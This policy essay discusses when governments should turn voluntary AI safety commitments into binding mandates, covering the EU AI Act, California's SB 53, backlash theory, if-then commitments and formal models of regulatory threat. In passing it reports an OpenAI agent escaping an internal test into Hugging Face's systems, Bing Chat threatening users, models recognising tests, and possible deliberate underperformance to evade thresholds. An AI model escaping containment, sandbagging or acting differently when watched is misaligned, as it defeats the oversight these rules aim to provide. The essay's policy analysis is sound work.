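# When to make AI safety obligations binding: voluntary commitments, mandates and political backlash

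## The timing question and its terms

To get AI companies to take safety measures, governments can ask for voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no court or regulator can enforce as such. They can also pass mandates, which are legal obligations that an authority can enforce. There is also soft law, which consists of norms that states or companies agree on in writing without making them legally binding, such as declarations, codes and guidelines. Since 2023 governments have tried all three on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often with promises first and statutes later. The timing question is when to move from promises to statutes.

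The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the timing problem an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for firm data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Acting early also carries a political risk. If a mandate arrives before a regulator is able to apply it or a coalition is willing to defend it, its opponents may remove it altogether.

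### From a promise to a licence

One example of a safety obligation is that a developer should test a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Testers might check whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or could break into a company's network unaided. Deliberately trying to provoke the model's worst behaviour is usually called red-teaming. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

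The weakest form of this duty is a public promise. Sixteen companies signed a set of voluntary commitments to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. The first was to carry out internal and external red-teaming for risks including chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. Outsiders could read what a company chose to publish but had no right to see the tests. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments came with no penalties and no mechanism for monitoring them. A company that broke one therefore risked some embarrassment at most. In July 2023 the promise covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry, so a company slightly behind the leaders had promised nothing about its next release. That September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than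 the company's own best. The signatories said they intended to keep the promises until regulation on the same issues came into force, which makes the White House text an early case of sequencing, the deliberate ordering of steps towards a binding rule.

A published safety framework is more specific. It sets out how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve, typically by naming the capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. If a company reports its results, outsiders can compare its conduct with its framework, but the company can rewrite the framework. A company that knowingly makes a false claim about testing might face trouble under consumer or securities law, though the case would be about the deception rather than the failure to test.

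A code of practice backed by law comes next. The European Union has one for general-purpose models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Signing is optional, but the duties behind the code, set out in the EU's AI Act, are binding. Following the code gives a company a convenient way to show that it complies with the Act. A regulator can ask a signatory how it follows the code, and a company that departs from it has to show compliance another way.

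A statutory disclosure duty requires a developer to publish certain information, such as its safety framework or a summary of its tests before each release. California's SB 53 is largely a law of this kind. An authority can check whether the document exists and is true, and can penalise a developer that publishes nothing or lies. If the law requires only disclosure, a developer that tests badly and says so honestly has not broken it.

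An enforceable conduct duty closes that gap by requiring the test itself, but the regulator then needs a way to check more than the paperwork. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Act now lets the European Commission evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It is unclear how far these powers apply before release. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of an internal test and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, asked OpenAI for information, along with Anthropic, which had found similar incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Act generally exempts research and testing before market entry, except for tests under real-world conditions,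 and that specialists therefore doubt it applies here. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The European duty is therefore weakest during pre-release testing.

Under a licence, the developer may not release the model until an authority has reviewed the test results, perhaps repeated the tests, and approved the release. Releasing without permission is a breach even if the model turns out to be safe. Most countries approve medicines this way. A licensing authority that can't judge every model on time will either approve everything or create a queue.

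### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three dimensions that the word "binding" combines. The paper concerns international agreements but takes the domestic statute as its model of hard law. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the actor, whose behaviour then falls under the scrutiny of a legal system. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to implement, interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it and possibly to make further rules.

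Each is a matter of degree and each can vary without the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but hands almost no authority to anyone. The Sherman Act, the foundation of American antitrust law, is vague and binding, with strong courts and agencies to work out what it means. Applied to the testing duty, the dimensions give roughly this picture (the ratings are rough, and not Abbott and colleagues' own):

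| Step | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | None | Usually low | None |
| Published company framework | None | Medium, at the company's choice | None |
| Code of practice backed by law | Indirect: the code is optional, the duty beneath it is not | Often high | Medium to high |
| Statutory disclosure duty | High for publishing, low for testing | High on what to publish | Medium |
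| Enforceable conduct duty | High | Varies with the statute | High |
| Licence | High | Varies with the statute | Very high: the authority rules on each release |

Legislators can also weaken a formally binding duty through its wording. In treaty examples collected by Abbott and colleagues, parties need only "endeavor" to do something, may take their own circumstances into account, or may withdraw when they judge their supreme interests to be at stake. An AI statute that required developers to "seek to" test their models would be legally binding but would oblige them to do very little.

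A more precise rule is not always more constraining, either. Their example is a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which may slow nobody down if drivers normally do 50, while "drive slowly" might. A statute that lists particular tests could likewise require less than careful developers already do. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. A test written into law this year may therefore miss dangerous capabilities next year.

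This matters for timing because a vague rule needs someone to interpret it. A general standard like "due care" works where courts and agencies are well established, because they make it definite case by case. Elsewhere, Abbott and colleagues observe, the actors the rule is meant to govern mostly interpret it themselves. An early, vague AI mandate without a working regulator would be in that position. Abbott and colleagues do not claim that more legalisation is better, and they deliberately leave compliance out of their definition of legalisation so that one can still ask whether harder law changes behaviour.

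### Four dates in the life of a law

Legislators adopt a law on one date, and it enters into force, becoming part of the legal order, on another. A given duty applies from the date people must obey it. The first penalty, if there is one, comes later still.

Years can pass between a law's entry into force and its enforcement. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine those providers until 2 August 2026. That year was a grace period, a time when a duty applies but penalties do not. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August, three weeks after the grace period ended, the AI Office sent out its first formal requests for information. In October 2026, Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had not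 yet found a breach or imposed a sanction.

Duties in the same law can start to apply on different dates, and legislators can move those dates. The Digital Omnibus, an EU regulation amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, but its new bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material applied only from 2 December, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). The regulation also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and Colorado's legislature postponed its own AI Act.

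Much of the disagreement about whether a rule came "too early" is about which date to count from. The EU moved early if we count from when it adopted its rules, but it has hardly started if we count from the first penalty. The period between adoption and application is also a likely time for political backlash, since companies can already see what compliance will cost them and the public has no benefits to defend yet.

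### What a mandate needs in order to work

Five supporting institutions come up again and again. Each has a job to do for the testing duty.

- A staffed regulator has to understand the tests and have its own ways of learning what happened. After the Hugging Face incident Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports the complaint and also lists the channels the Commission has since opened for the public, for downstream businesses and for whistleblowers.
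- Technical standards say which tests count and what result is good enough.
- Qualified auditors can repeat or inspect the work, if the regulator can't do it all.
- Courts settle disputes about what the law covers, such as whether it reaches a model still in testing.
- A political coalition (voters, advocacy groups, sometimes companies that already comply) defends the rule when somebody tries to remove it.

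The authorities needed to enforce a law are not automatically in place when it starts to apply. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a single contact point for market surveillance under the AI Act. By March 2026, only eight had notified the Commission of one, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites.

### Telling backlash from other kinds of failure

"Backlash" has a stricter meaning in political science than in everyday use, where it often describes a rule being dropped or delayed. *Conceptualising backlash politics* (Alter and Zürn, 2020) sets three requirements: a retrograde objective, meaning a return to some prior condition; extraordinary goals and tactics that challenge the accepted ways of doing politics; and enough reach to have entered mainstream public discourse. Nostalgia, emotional appeals, taboo-breaking and the reshaping of institutions often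 speed up a backlash. It may fade, create new political divisions, or succeed in restoring the prior condition.

Johanna Speyer objects that the definition hardly distinguishes backlash from ordinary contestation of norms, while Alter and Zürn (2020), in *Theorising backlash politics*, hold that backlash is a distinct category. Mansbridge and Shames (2008), in *Toward a Theory of Backlash*, would limit the term to coercive power, excluding persuasion. Patterson, in *Climate policy backlash*, a review of research on opposition to climate measures, warns against defining the concept too neatly, since real cases can be ordinary and extraordinary politics at once.

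For AI rules, the condition about public discourse is the hardest to keep. Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez (2026), in *Backlash Against Rights*, describe a "veiled" form of backlash that works from inside state agencies through tactics that look legal, and that succeeds more easily because few people notice it. Repealing a safety statute has the same legal effect whether or not the campaign against it was public, so a somewhat wider definition than Alter and Zürn's is more useful for the timing question. Backlash here means organised opposition, triggered by a rule or a proposed rule, that seeks to remove it or to weaken the institutions behind it. The retrograde aim remains a requirement, while extraordinary tactics and publicity become matters of degree.

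Backlash is most easily confused with ordinary lobbying. Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez distinguish pushback, which uses the established channels and accepts the agency's authority, from backlash, which attacks the channels or the agency. A company that asks the regulator to accept a cheaper biological test, or sues over a single order, is pushing back. A campaign to strip the regulator of its power to demand tests is backlash. A campaign to repeal the whole testing duty by a normal vote falls between the two. Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez would probably call it pushback, but it is backlash on the wider definition because it aims to remove the duty. Whether preemption, where a higher level of government bars lower levels from making or enforcing their own rules, counts as backlash depends on what replaces those rules. If a comparable national duty replaces them, the supporters may simply want uniformity.

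A readiness failure occurs when a rule cannot apply on time because its supporting institutions are missing. The rule would have been late even if nobody had opposed it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities when they postponed the EU's high-risk duties. On this official account, the postponement looks like a readiness failure. But the official account doesn't settle the question, because opponents can deny a regulator staff and then point out that it isn't ready. In that case, the institution is missing because of the backlash.

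Legislators revise a rule on the merits when they can name a specific defect and the amended rule still pursues the original aim. If the testing duty accidentally covers small research groups, an amendment exempting them meets this test, but one exempting nearly everyone effectively removes the duty. Mixed cases are common. The Digital Omnibus delayed some duties but also added new prohibitions, which suggests that it was not purely a product of backlash.

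### What nobody can observe

Every claim about timing compares what happened with what would have happened if the same rule had been adopted in the same place a few years earlier or later. That alternative cannot be observed, because a legislature adopts a given law only once. If the law collapses, its critics can say it came too soon, and its supporters can say it came too late, after the industry had organised. The collapse alone is consistent with both explanations.

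Comparing early laws with late ones gives only limited evidence about timing, because legislators choose when to act. They tend to act early where support is already strong, so an early law may last because of that support rather than its timing. Others act after a disaster, when almost any rule would pass. Some bills never reach a vote because their sponsors expect to lose the fight, so the record of enacted laws omits many of the cases that would have gone worst. AI models also change while the government waits, so a testing duty from 2023 and one from 2026 would govern quite different systems.

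Voluntary commitments have the same problem, because a company that promised to test its models and did so might have tested them anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did. That would help, although readers would still have to rely on the company's own account of what it would have done otherwise.

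As partial substitutes, researchers can compare similar jurisdictions that legislated at different times, follow one industry across a change in the law, or run experiments that randomly vary the rule people read about. Experiments allow a clean comparison, but their subjects react only to a description of a rule and don't have to comply with it or spend money fighting it.

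## Arguments for building institutions first and for binding early

Most arguments about when to regulate a technology start from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, firms and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited the early years of the motor car, when a British Royal Commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

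AI legislators have already had this problem. Anton Leicht's *A Moving Target* (July 2025) describes how the drafters of the EU's AI Act first aimed at finished systems, then added general-purpose models at the last minute, with thresholds for the computing power used in training. Developers then found they could improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, which training thresholds don't capture well.

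Collingridge assumed that waiting would at least bring knowledge. That is less certain when the technology changes as fast as people can study it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant named this difficulty the "pacing problem" in 2011, and Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) applies the idea to language models.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, but laws can be as hard to correct as technologies. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), gives the example of the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews can take more than four or five years and have delayed clean-energy projects.

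### Soft law as a stage

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal make the general case for starting with soft law in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They use the term broadly, for any arrangement weak on obligation, precision or delegation, so even a binding treaty counts if its terms are vague or no court applies it. States that can't predict what burdens an agreement will impose on them will often accept a soft version when they would refuse a hard one. They can then find out how burdensome the rules are, and whether the other parties keep their word, before they accept anything stricter. Some soft agreements harden later, but Abbott and Snidal don't count the ones that stay soft as failures, since a soft agreement may be the best one available.

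Wildeford makes a similar argument about AI companies. He says airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations, and those practices later formed the basis of federal rules. In the same way, one AI company writes an internal policy, governments bring several companies together around common goals, and the practices that prove workable become industry custom. If too few companies follow the custom, legislators can write it into law. Courts may make it binding sooner, because in negligence cases they often look at what similar companies do. A promise that most of the industry keeps can therefore become part of what "reasonable care" means.

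Wildeford also explains why this might not work for AI. A company that keeps a promise while its rivals drop theirs loses time and market share, so each has a reason to break its promise even if all would prefer that everyone kept theirs. Knowing what rivals are doing doesn't help if they are cheating. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance and withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition. Aviation also had decades to turn custom into law. Wildeford concludes that pledges are a good start and will probably have to become binding, which leaves open how long the voluntary stage should last.

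### Premature load bearing

Research on governments in poor countries gives a different reason for delay. In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe "premature load bearing", in which reformers give a weak organisation a task it can't yet perform and the attempt leaves it weaker. For example, the higher a tariff is, the more an importer saves by bribing a customs official instead of paying it. If the government sets a high tariff before the customs office can police its own staff, officials can get used to taking bribes and people stop following the written rule. Later reformers then have to undo those habits as well as train staff.

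An AI regulator with only a handful of engineers would be under similar strain if it had to approve every new model. Developers would press for quick answers, staff would start approving paperwork they couldn't check, and companies would learn that approval was a formality. The failure would come from the regulator's lack of readiness, though opponents could use it afterwards.

A new regulator should still have some duties. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock think organisations gain capability by working on real problems in small steps. A regulator without duties gets no such practice and may not get a budget either. Their theory better supports starting with light duties, such as collecting incident reports before approving releases. The comparison with customs offices is also loose. An AI agency in a rich country is less likely to be weakened by bribery than by companies employing many of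 the people who understand the models.

Jack Snyder makes a parallel argument about human rights, except that what has to come first is a political coalition.

### Leicht's case against early mandates

Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (December 2024) that safety advocates had asked for binding rules too soon and should have spent the period after ChatGPT's release building institutions. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed California's SB 1047 that autumn, and President Biden's executive order on AI looked unlikely to survive the change of administration.

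Leicht starts from the fact that political attention arrived before the dangerous capabilities did. In late 2022 no model could give much help with a large cyberattack or a biological weapon, so advocates had to propose rules for systems that didn't exist. Leicht accepted that the risks were real and doubted only that governments should already be legislating against them. But advocates can't choose when legislators will listen. If they let one chance to legislate pass, they are betting that another will come before the harm does. Leicht more or less grants this when he says that anyone who believed this was the only chance should have pushed harder.

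Leicht also argues that early mandates reduced advocates' credibility, because strict rules need a vivid justification. Policy organisations hedged their warnings, but the hedges were lost in short meetings and press coverage. When later evidence suggested that the models of the time posed limited biological risk, advocates who had relied on that risk lost standing. This example is weaker now, because by 2025 several companies could no longer rule the risk out, as Bengio and colleagues report, so the warning was perhaps a year or two early. But Leicht's point was about how policymakers saw the advocates, and policymakers may not have revised their opinion.

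He adds that rules against future risks impose burdens now and bring benefits later. This seems right as a description of the politics, but waiting also gives companies time to entrench themselves. A developer that has built its products and contracts around rapid releases has more to lose from a testing requirement than it had a few years earlier, and more money to fight it. Leicht says little in his essay about this half of Collingridge's dilemma.

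Leicht argues that a failed mandate leaves its opponents organised. The critics of SB 1047, from open-source academics to smaller AI companies, largely kept opposing it even after its sponsors made substantial concessions. Next time they would already know each other and know which arguments worked. Advocates had also acquired allies who made them look partisan, such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA in California and the broad civil-society coalition behind the AI Act. But it's hard to tell whether SB 1047 created this opposition or only revealed it, since an industry has reason to organise against almost any serious rule. California did enact SB 53 the following year, so either the opposition was weaker than Leicht feared or it had already got the state to settle for disclosure.

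Leicht proposed putting the effort into AI safety institutes instead, the government bodies that Britain, the United States and others set up to study and test advanced models. The institutes had gained expertise and a good reputation with little opposition, since they couldn't order companies to do anything. He expected their recommendations to be influential when the next opportunity for regulation came.

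However, an institute without a statute depends on whichever government is in power. The Trump administration renamed the American institute (Jordamøn, 2026, *LLMs on Lockdown*). A new name need not change the work, but a government that can rename an office on its own authority can usually also redirect it or cut its staff. Leicht blames the American institute's troubles on its connection with more contentious policy. One could equally blame the missing statute, as his own remedy suggests, since he wanted governments to establish the institutes in law. Doing so also requires a legislative majority, though an easier one to assemble.

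Leicht acknowledges that his argument depends on risks growing fairly smoothly, with visible but survivable incidents before any catastrophe, and that it is less persuasive if risks jump. Wildeford explains why with the 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam, which killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. If the collapse had killed everyone on Earth, nobody would have been left to pass that law. A good safety record isn't much reassurance either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. By July 2025 Leicht had doubts himself, writing that a new technical approach could raise capabilities almost overnight and that a government that waited for effects on jobs or growth might find out too late.

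### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues dispute the usual assumption behind arguments for waiting, that the evidence will come in the meantime. Companies hold much of the relevant evidence and often have good reasons to keep it to themselves. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, in case the documents turn up in court. A government that requires strong evidence before it acts may therefore delay the rules that would produce that evidence.

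Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that poor evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to pass process rules sooner. They list fifteen process measures, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of these, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

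They are also suspicious of demands for more proof, which industries used to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. This history doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is stalling, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating them all alike. But they report that one prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry ties that the article didn't disclose.

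The argument is more convincing for some measures than for others. Registering a model is paperwork, and Casper and colleagues are probably right that mistakes there would do little harm. Independent risk assessment requires auditors who can examine an unreleased model, and a law that demanded it before there were enough of them would run into the load-bearing problem. Companies might also resist rules that only concern process, since a company that expects disclosure to lead to stricter rules has a reason to fight it now. Casper and colleagues accept that stricter rules may follow and see nothing wrong with a democracy acting on what it learns.

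Their position is closer to Leicht's than it first appears. They put government institutes first on their list, and Leicht's 2025 essay supports transparency duties. In 2024, however, he listed reporting obligations among the burdens that make early safety policy unpopular. The remaining dispute is whether the information from a modest disclosure law is worth the opposition the law provokes.

### Designs meant to escape the choice

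A legislature can also pass a rule now but have it apply only once the danger is close. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place and will delay deployment or development if they aren't ready. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

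In Karnofsky's main example, X, which he calls a tripwire capability, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Y requires the developer to deploy the model so that a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

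Much of the appeal is political. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can agree on the same text, because the sceptic expects it to require little more than testing. Karnofsky (2024) reported significant interest from industry leaders and governments by December 2024. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that the researchers calling for evidence-based policy had asked for something very similar, a blueprint that matches possible conditions to policy responses.

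The design needs a reliable test for X. Ideally, researchers would give novices a model and basic equipment and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer discusses substitutes, from laboratory tasks with a less dangerous pathogen to simple question-and-answer tests, which are the cheapest and most common. These are easier than the real task, so a poor score suggests that a model is safe in this respect, but a good score doesn't show that it is dangerous. The rule therefore needs a buffer, so that mitigations start before the capability is clearly present. Testers also need the skill to elicit the model's best performance, which is harder if models increasingly recognise tests, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

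In the 2025 essay, Leicht expects if-then laws to do badly. Companies wouldn't know when a law would apply to them if its trigger were vague, such as the judgement of an expert panel. If the trigger were a precise set of tests, developers could train a model towards them or have it underperform to stay outside the law. He also thinks legislators would get little credit for passing a law that does nothing for years. A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, describes a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause development if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, and says that models have since met or nearly met conditions of this kind. Nobody had made that commitment, so nobody broke it, but people do seem to get used to a threshold as models approach it. An if-then law would need an authority outside the company that can declare the condition met.

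Legislators have more often used computing power or cost as a trigger. Regulators can check these without judging what a model can do, but they are a poor guide to danger. Casper and colleagues defend them as perhaps the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well, especially for process duties, where an error means some unneeded paperwork. In a licensing system, the same error could keep a harmless model off the market, so a crude trigger may be acceptable only when the duty is light. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would make the consequence of crossing a threshold milder. Its proposal for AI systems that automate AI research would give companies that crossed one incentives to move resources into applying AI or making it safer.

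A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This follows Collingridge's advice, because a mistaken rule expires without anyone having to repeal it. A good rule also expires if its supporters can't assemble a second majority, so the clause works only if someone evaluates the rule before the deadline and a coalition is ready to renew it. Companies might also delay investing in compliance if they expect the duty to lapse. When the expiring provision restrains regulators, the opponents of regulation need the second majority instead. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* describes a provision of this kind in a draft federal bill, which would stop states from enforcing laws on the development of AI models for three years while leaving them free to regulate after deployment.

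The remaining design imposes disclosure duties before conduct duties. It depends on penalties for false statements, officials who can understand what companies send them, and a legislature willing to act if the reports reveal problems. If the legislature isn't willing, disclosure may become the final step. Leicht thinks the design is also hard to sell to politicians, because advocates who call AI the riskiest technology ever and then ask for a few reporting rules aren't offering a solution that matches the problem.

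### The argument since the summer of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents of summer 2026 look like the visible, survivable warnings that Leicht's condition required. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published on 3 September.

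Leicht has become more doubtful about warnings. In an interview after the break-in, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he said he saw very few scenarios in which incidents grow gradually worse and public awareness rises with them. He thought that cyberattacks still seem abstract to most people, and that the loss-of-control scenarios that would move people to act would mostly be catastrophic already. This weakens the case for waiting under the condition he set in 2024. But he prefers safety measures that informed officials could adopt now to broad legislation driven by public alarm, which he thinks would tend to produce bad rules.

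Leicht has hardly changed his view that institutions are needed. The Trump administration had been hostile to AI regulation until Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, in April. In June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public, according to Lawfare, which also cites its editor Alan Rozenshtein's view that export controls had become a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems. Leicht says the administration overreacted to Mythos because nobody had built the capacity or expertise for a milder response. That supports building institutions first. It also supports an early statute, because the United States already had a safety institute and, by Leicht's account, still lacked the capacity, and because the government, without a law, used coercion anyway, through a tool meant for something else.

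The Hugging Face incident also exposed a gap in rules focused on pre-release testing, since the agents responsible were still undergoing internal evaluation at OpenAI. CSET's Helen Toner (2026) argued that oversight must cover the systems companies use internally. Leicht warns that restrictions on released models can push more development inside the companies. The incident supports his earlier worry that legislators will regulate the wrong things, at least for duties governing conduct. Reporting duties are less prone to that mistake. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, treat the episode as evidence for stronger information-sharing requirements, much as Casper and colleagues would have predicted.

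Leicht expects the next opportunity in 2027, once the midterm elections have shown politicians how much voters care. OpenAI says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that it is already here. The company asks for mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities and promises to support state laws until Congress acts. That doesn't fit well with the idea that mandates unite the industry against them, although a company can favour regulation in general and still oppose a particular bill. A capability-based law would also need the tests that Leicht judged inadequate in 2025. And the bill that passes may weaken existing rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would preempt so many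 state laws.

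## Models of waiting, regulatory threat and competitive racing

Leicht and his critics disagree partly because they make different guesses about the same few quantities, such as how likely an early law is to survive and how much a failed one harms the next attempt. Formal models can show how much the answer depends on each quantity and which assumptions an argument needs, but they can't supply the quantities themselves.

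### Binding now or waiting: a worked example

Suppose a government can try to pass a testing mandate now, or wait and try later. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published study. Without a law, AI causes harm H1 in the first period and H2 in the second. An attempt now succeeds with probability s, and the mandate then prevents both harms. If the attempt fails, H1 happens and the backlash cuts the chance of a later law from q to q − b. A later law prevents only H2.

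A government that waits suffers H1 for certain and H2 with probability 1 − q. The expected harm from waiting is therefore

H1 + (1 − q)H2

A government that binds now suffers harm only if the mandate fails, which gives

(1 − s)[H1 + (1 − q + b)H2]

Binding now is better if the second expression is smaller than the first. Rearranging gives

s/(1 − s) > bH2 / (H1 + (1 − q)H2)

The left side is the odds that the early mandate succeeds. The right side is the extra harm the backlash causes divided by the harm expected from waiting.

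Let H1 = 1, H2 = 10, b = 0.3 and q = 0.6. The expected harm from waiting is then 5, and a backlash would add 3, so acting now is justified only if the odds of success exceed 3 to 5, or s exceeds 0.375. If a later law is more likely, with q = 0.9, the expected harm from waiting is only 2, and s must exceed 0.6. A legislator who is confident of getting another chance should therefore demand better odds before acting now. If q is zero, there is no later law for a backlash to endanger, so any chance of success justifies trying. Leicht made an exception for this case.

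The example omits compliance costs, among other things. If complying early adds a one-off cost of 1, the threshold in the first case rises from 0.375 to about 0.43. The example also treats success as all or nothing. If the early law is instead certain to pass but prevents only half of each harm, and legislators then consider the matter closed, the remaining harm is 5.5, compared with the 5 expected from waiting. A weak early law can therefore be a mistake even without backlash, if it takes the place of a strong one.

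A later law might also be better designed, because legislators would know more by then. And b might be negative, since a failed bill can help the next one pass, as SB 1047 perhaps did for SB 53. The least realistic simplification is probably that q stays fixed while the government waits, since companies have strong reasons to change it.

### Volunteering just enough

Companies can make a law less likely by voluntarily doing part of what it would require. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this for pollution. Companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see what the companies have done and decide whether a campaign for a law is worth the effort of organising. If they organise one, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods.

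Because campaigning is expensive, consumers will accept somewhat less than the law would give them. Companies can therefore offer just enough that a campaign is no longer worth its cost. If campaigning is so expensive that consumers would never do it, companies offer nothing.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, give a simpler version that is easy to calculate. Let M be the level of protection a law would require, k the cost of campaigning, and ρ the chance that a campaign produces a law. The smallest voluntary effort V that prevents the campaign is

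V = M − k/ρ

In their model, M is 0.5, and an effort of z costs the industry z² and is worth z to the campaigners. Suppose k is 0.1 and a campaign has an even chance of success. The industry can then prevent the campaign with an effort of 0.3, which costs it 0.09, compared with an expected cost of 0.125 if it faces the campaign. The campaigners get 0.3, compared with the 0.15 they could expect from campaigning after paying for it. Both sides are better off, partly because no money is spent on a campaign.

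The main result in favour of self-regulation comes from Maxwell and colleagues, who find that when companies pre-empt a law by regulating themselves, consumers do at least as well as they would have done by lobbying. The result requires, roughly, that one side's lobbying does little to change how effective the other side's is. It also counts the saved lobbying costs as a benefit to the public, which is reasonable if everyone protected would have paid a share of the campaign.

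With AI, a few advocacy groups pay for the campaign and the people at risk mostly don't. In the numerical example, if the law has an even chance of passing, a bystander who would never have contributed to the campaign still gains from the industry's voluntary effort, receiving 0.3 instead of an expected 0.25. If the law is certain to pass, the industry needs to offer only 0.4, and the bystander gets that instead of the 0.5 the law would have delivered. With these numbers, accepting pledges in place of the campaign leaves bystanders worse off once the law's chance of passing exceeds about 72%.

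The earlier two-period example gives a similar test. Suppose companies' voluntary measures prevent some share of both harms but remove any chance of a later law. To be as good as waiting for the law, the measures must prevent about 55% of the total harm if q = 0.6, and about 82% if q = 0.9. Researchers have tested in experiments whether voluntary action displaces law.

The effect of self-regulation also depends on how the government responds. The abstract of *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* reports that self-regulation improves welfare if the regulator's only instrument is a mandate, but reduces it if the regulator opts for a voluntary agreement. The White House commitments of 2023 were an agreement of that kind. However, *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) suggests that such agreements may be weak tools that governments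 use when political opposition rules out environmental taxes. In that case the public loses little from the agreement, because no stricter rule was available.

Lyon and Maxwell show that a stronger threat of regulation can reduce voluntary action, though policymakers often assume it brings more. If campaigning costs only 0.02, the industry in their model volunteers 0.1 when a campaign has a 5% chance of success, nothing at 50%, and 0.48 when success is certain. At 5%, the industry can prevent the campaign at very little cost, while at 50%, prevention costs more than the industry expects to lose by letting the legislature decide. A period without new pledges is therefore not good evidence that companies have stopped worrying about a law.

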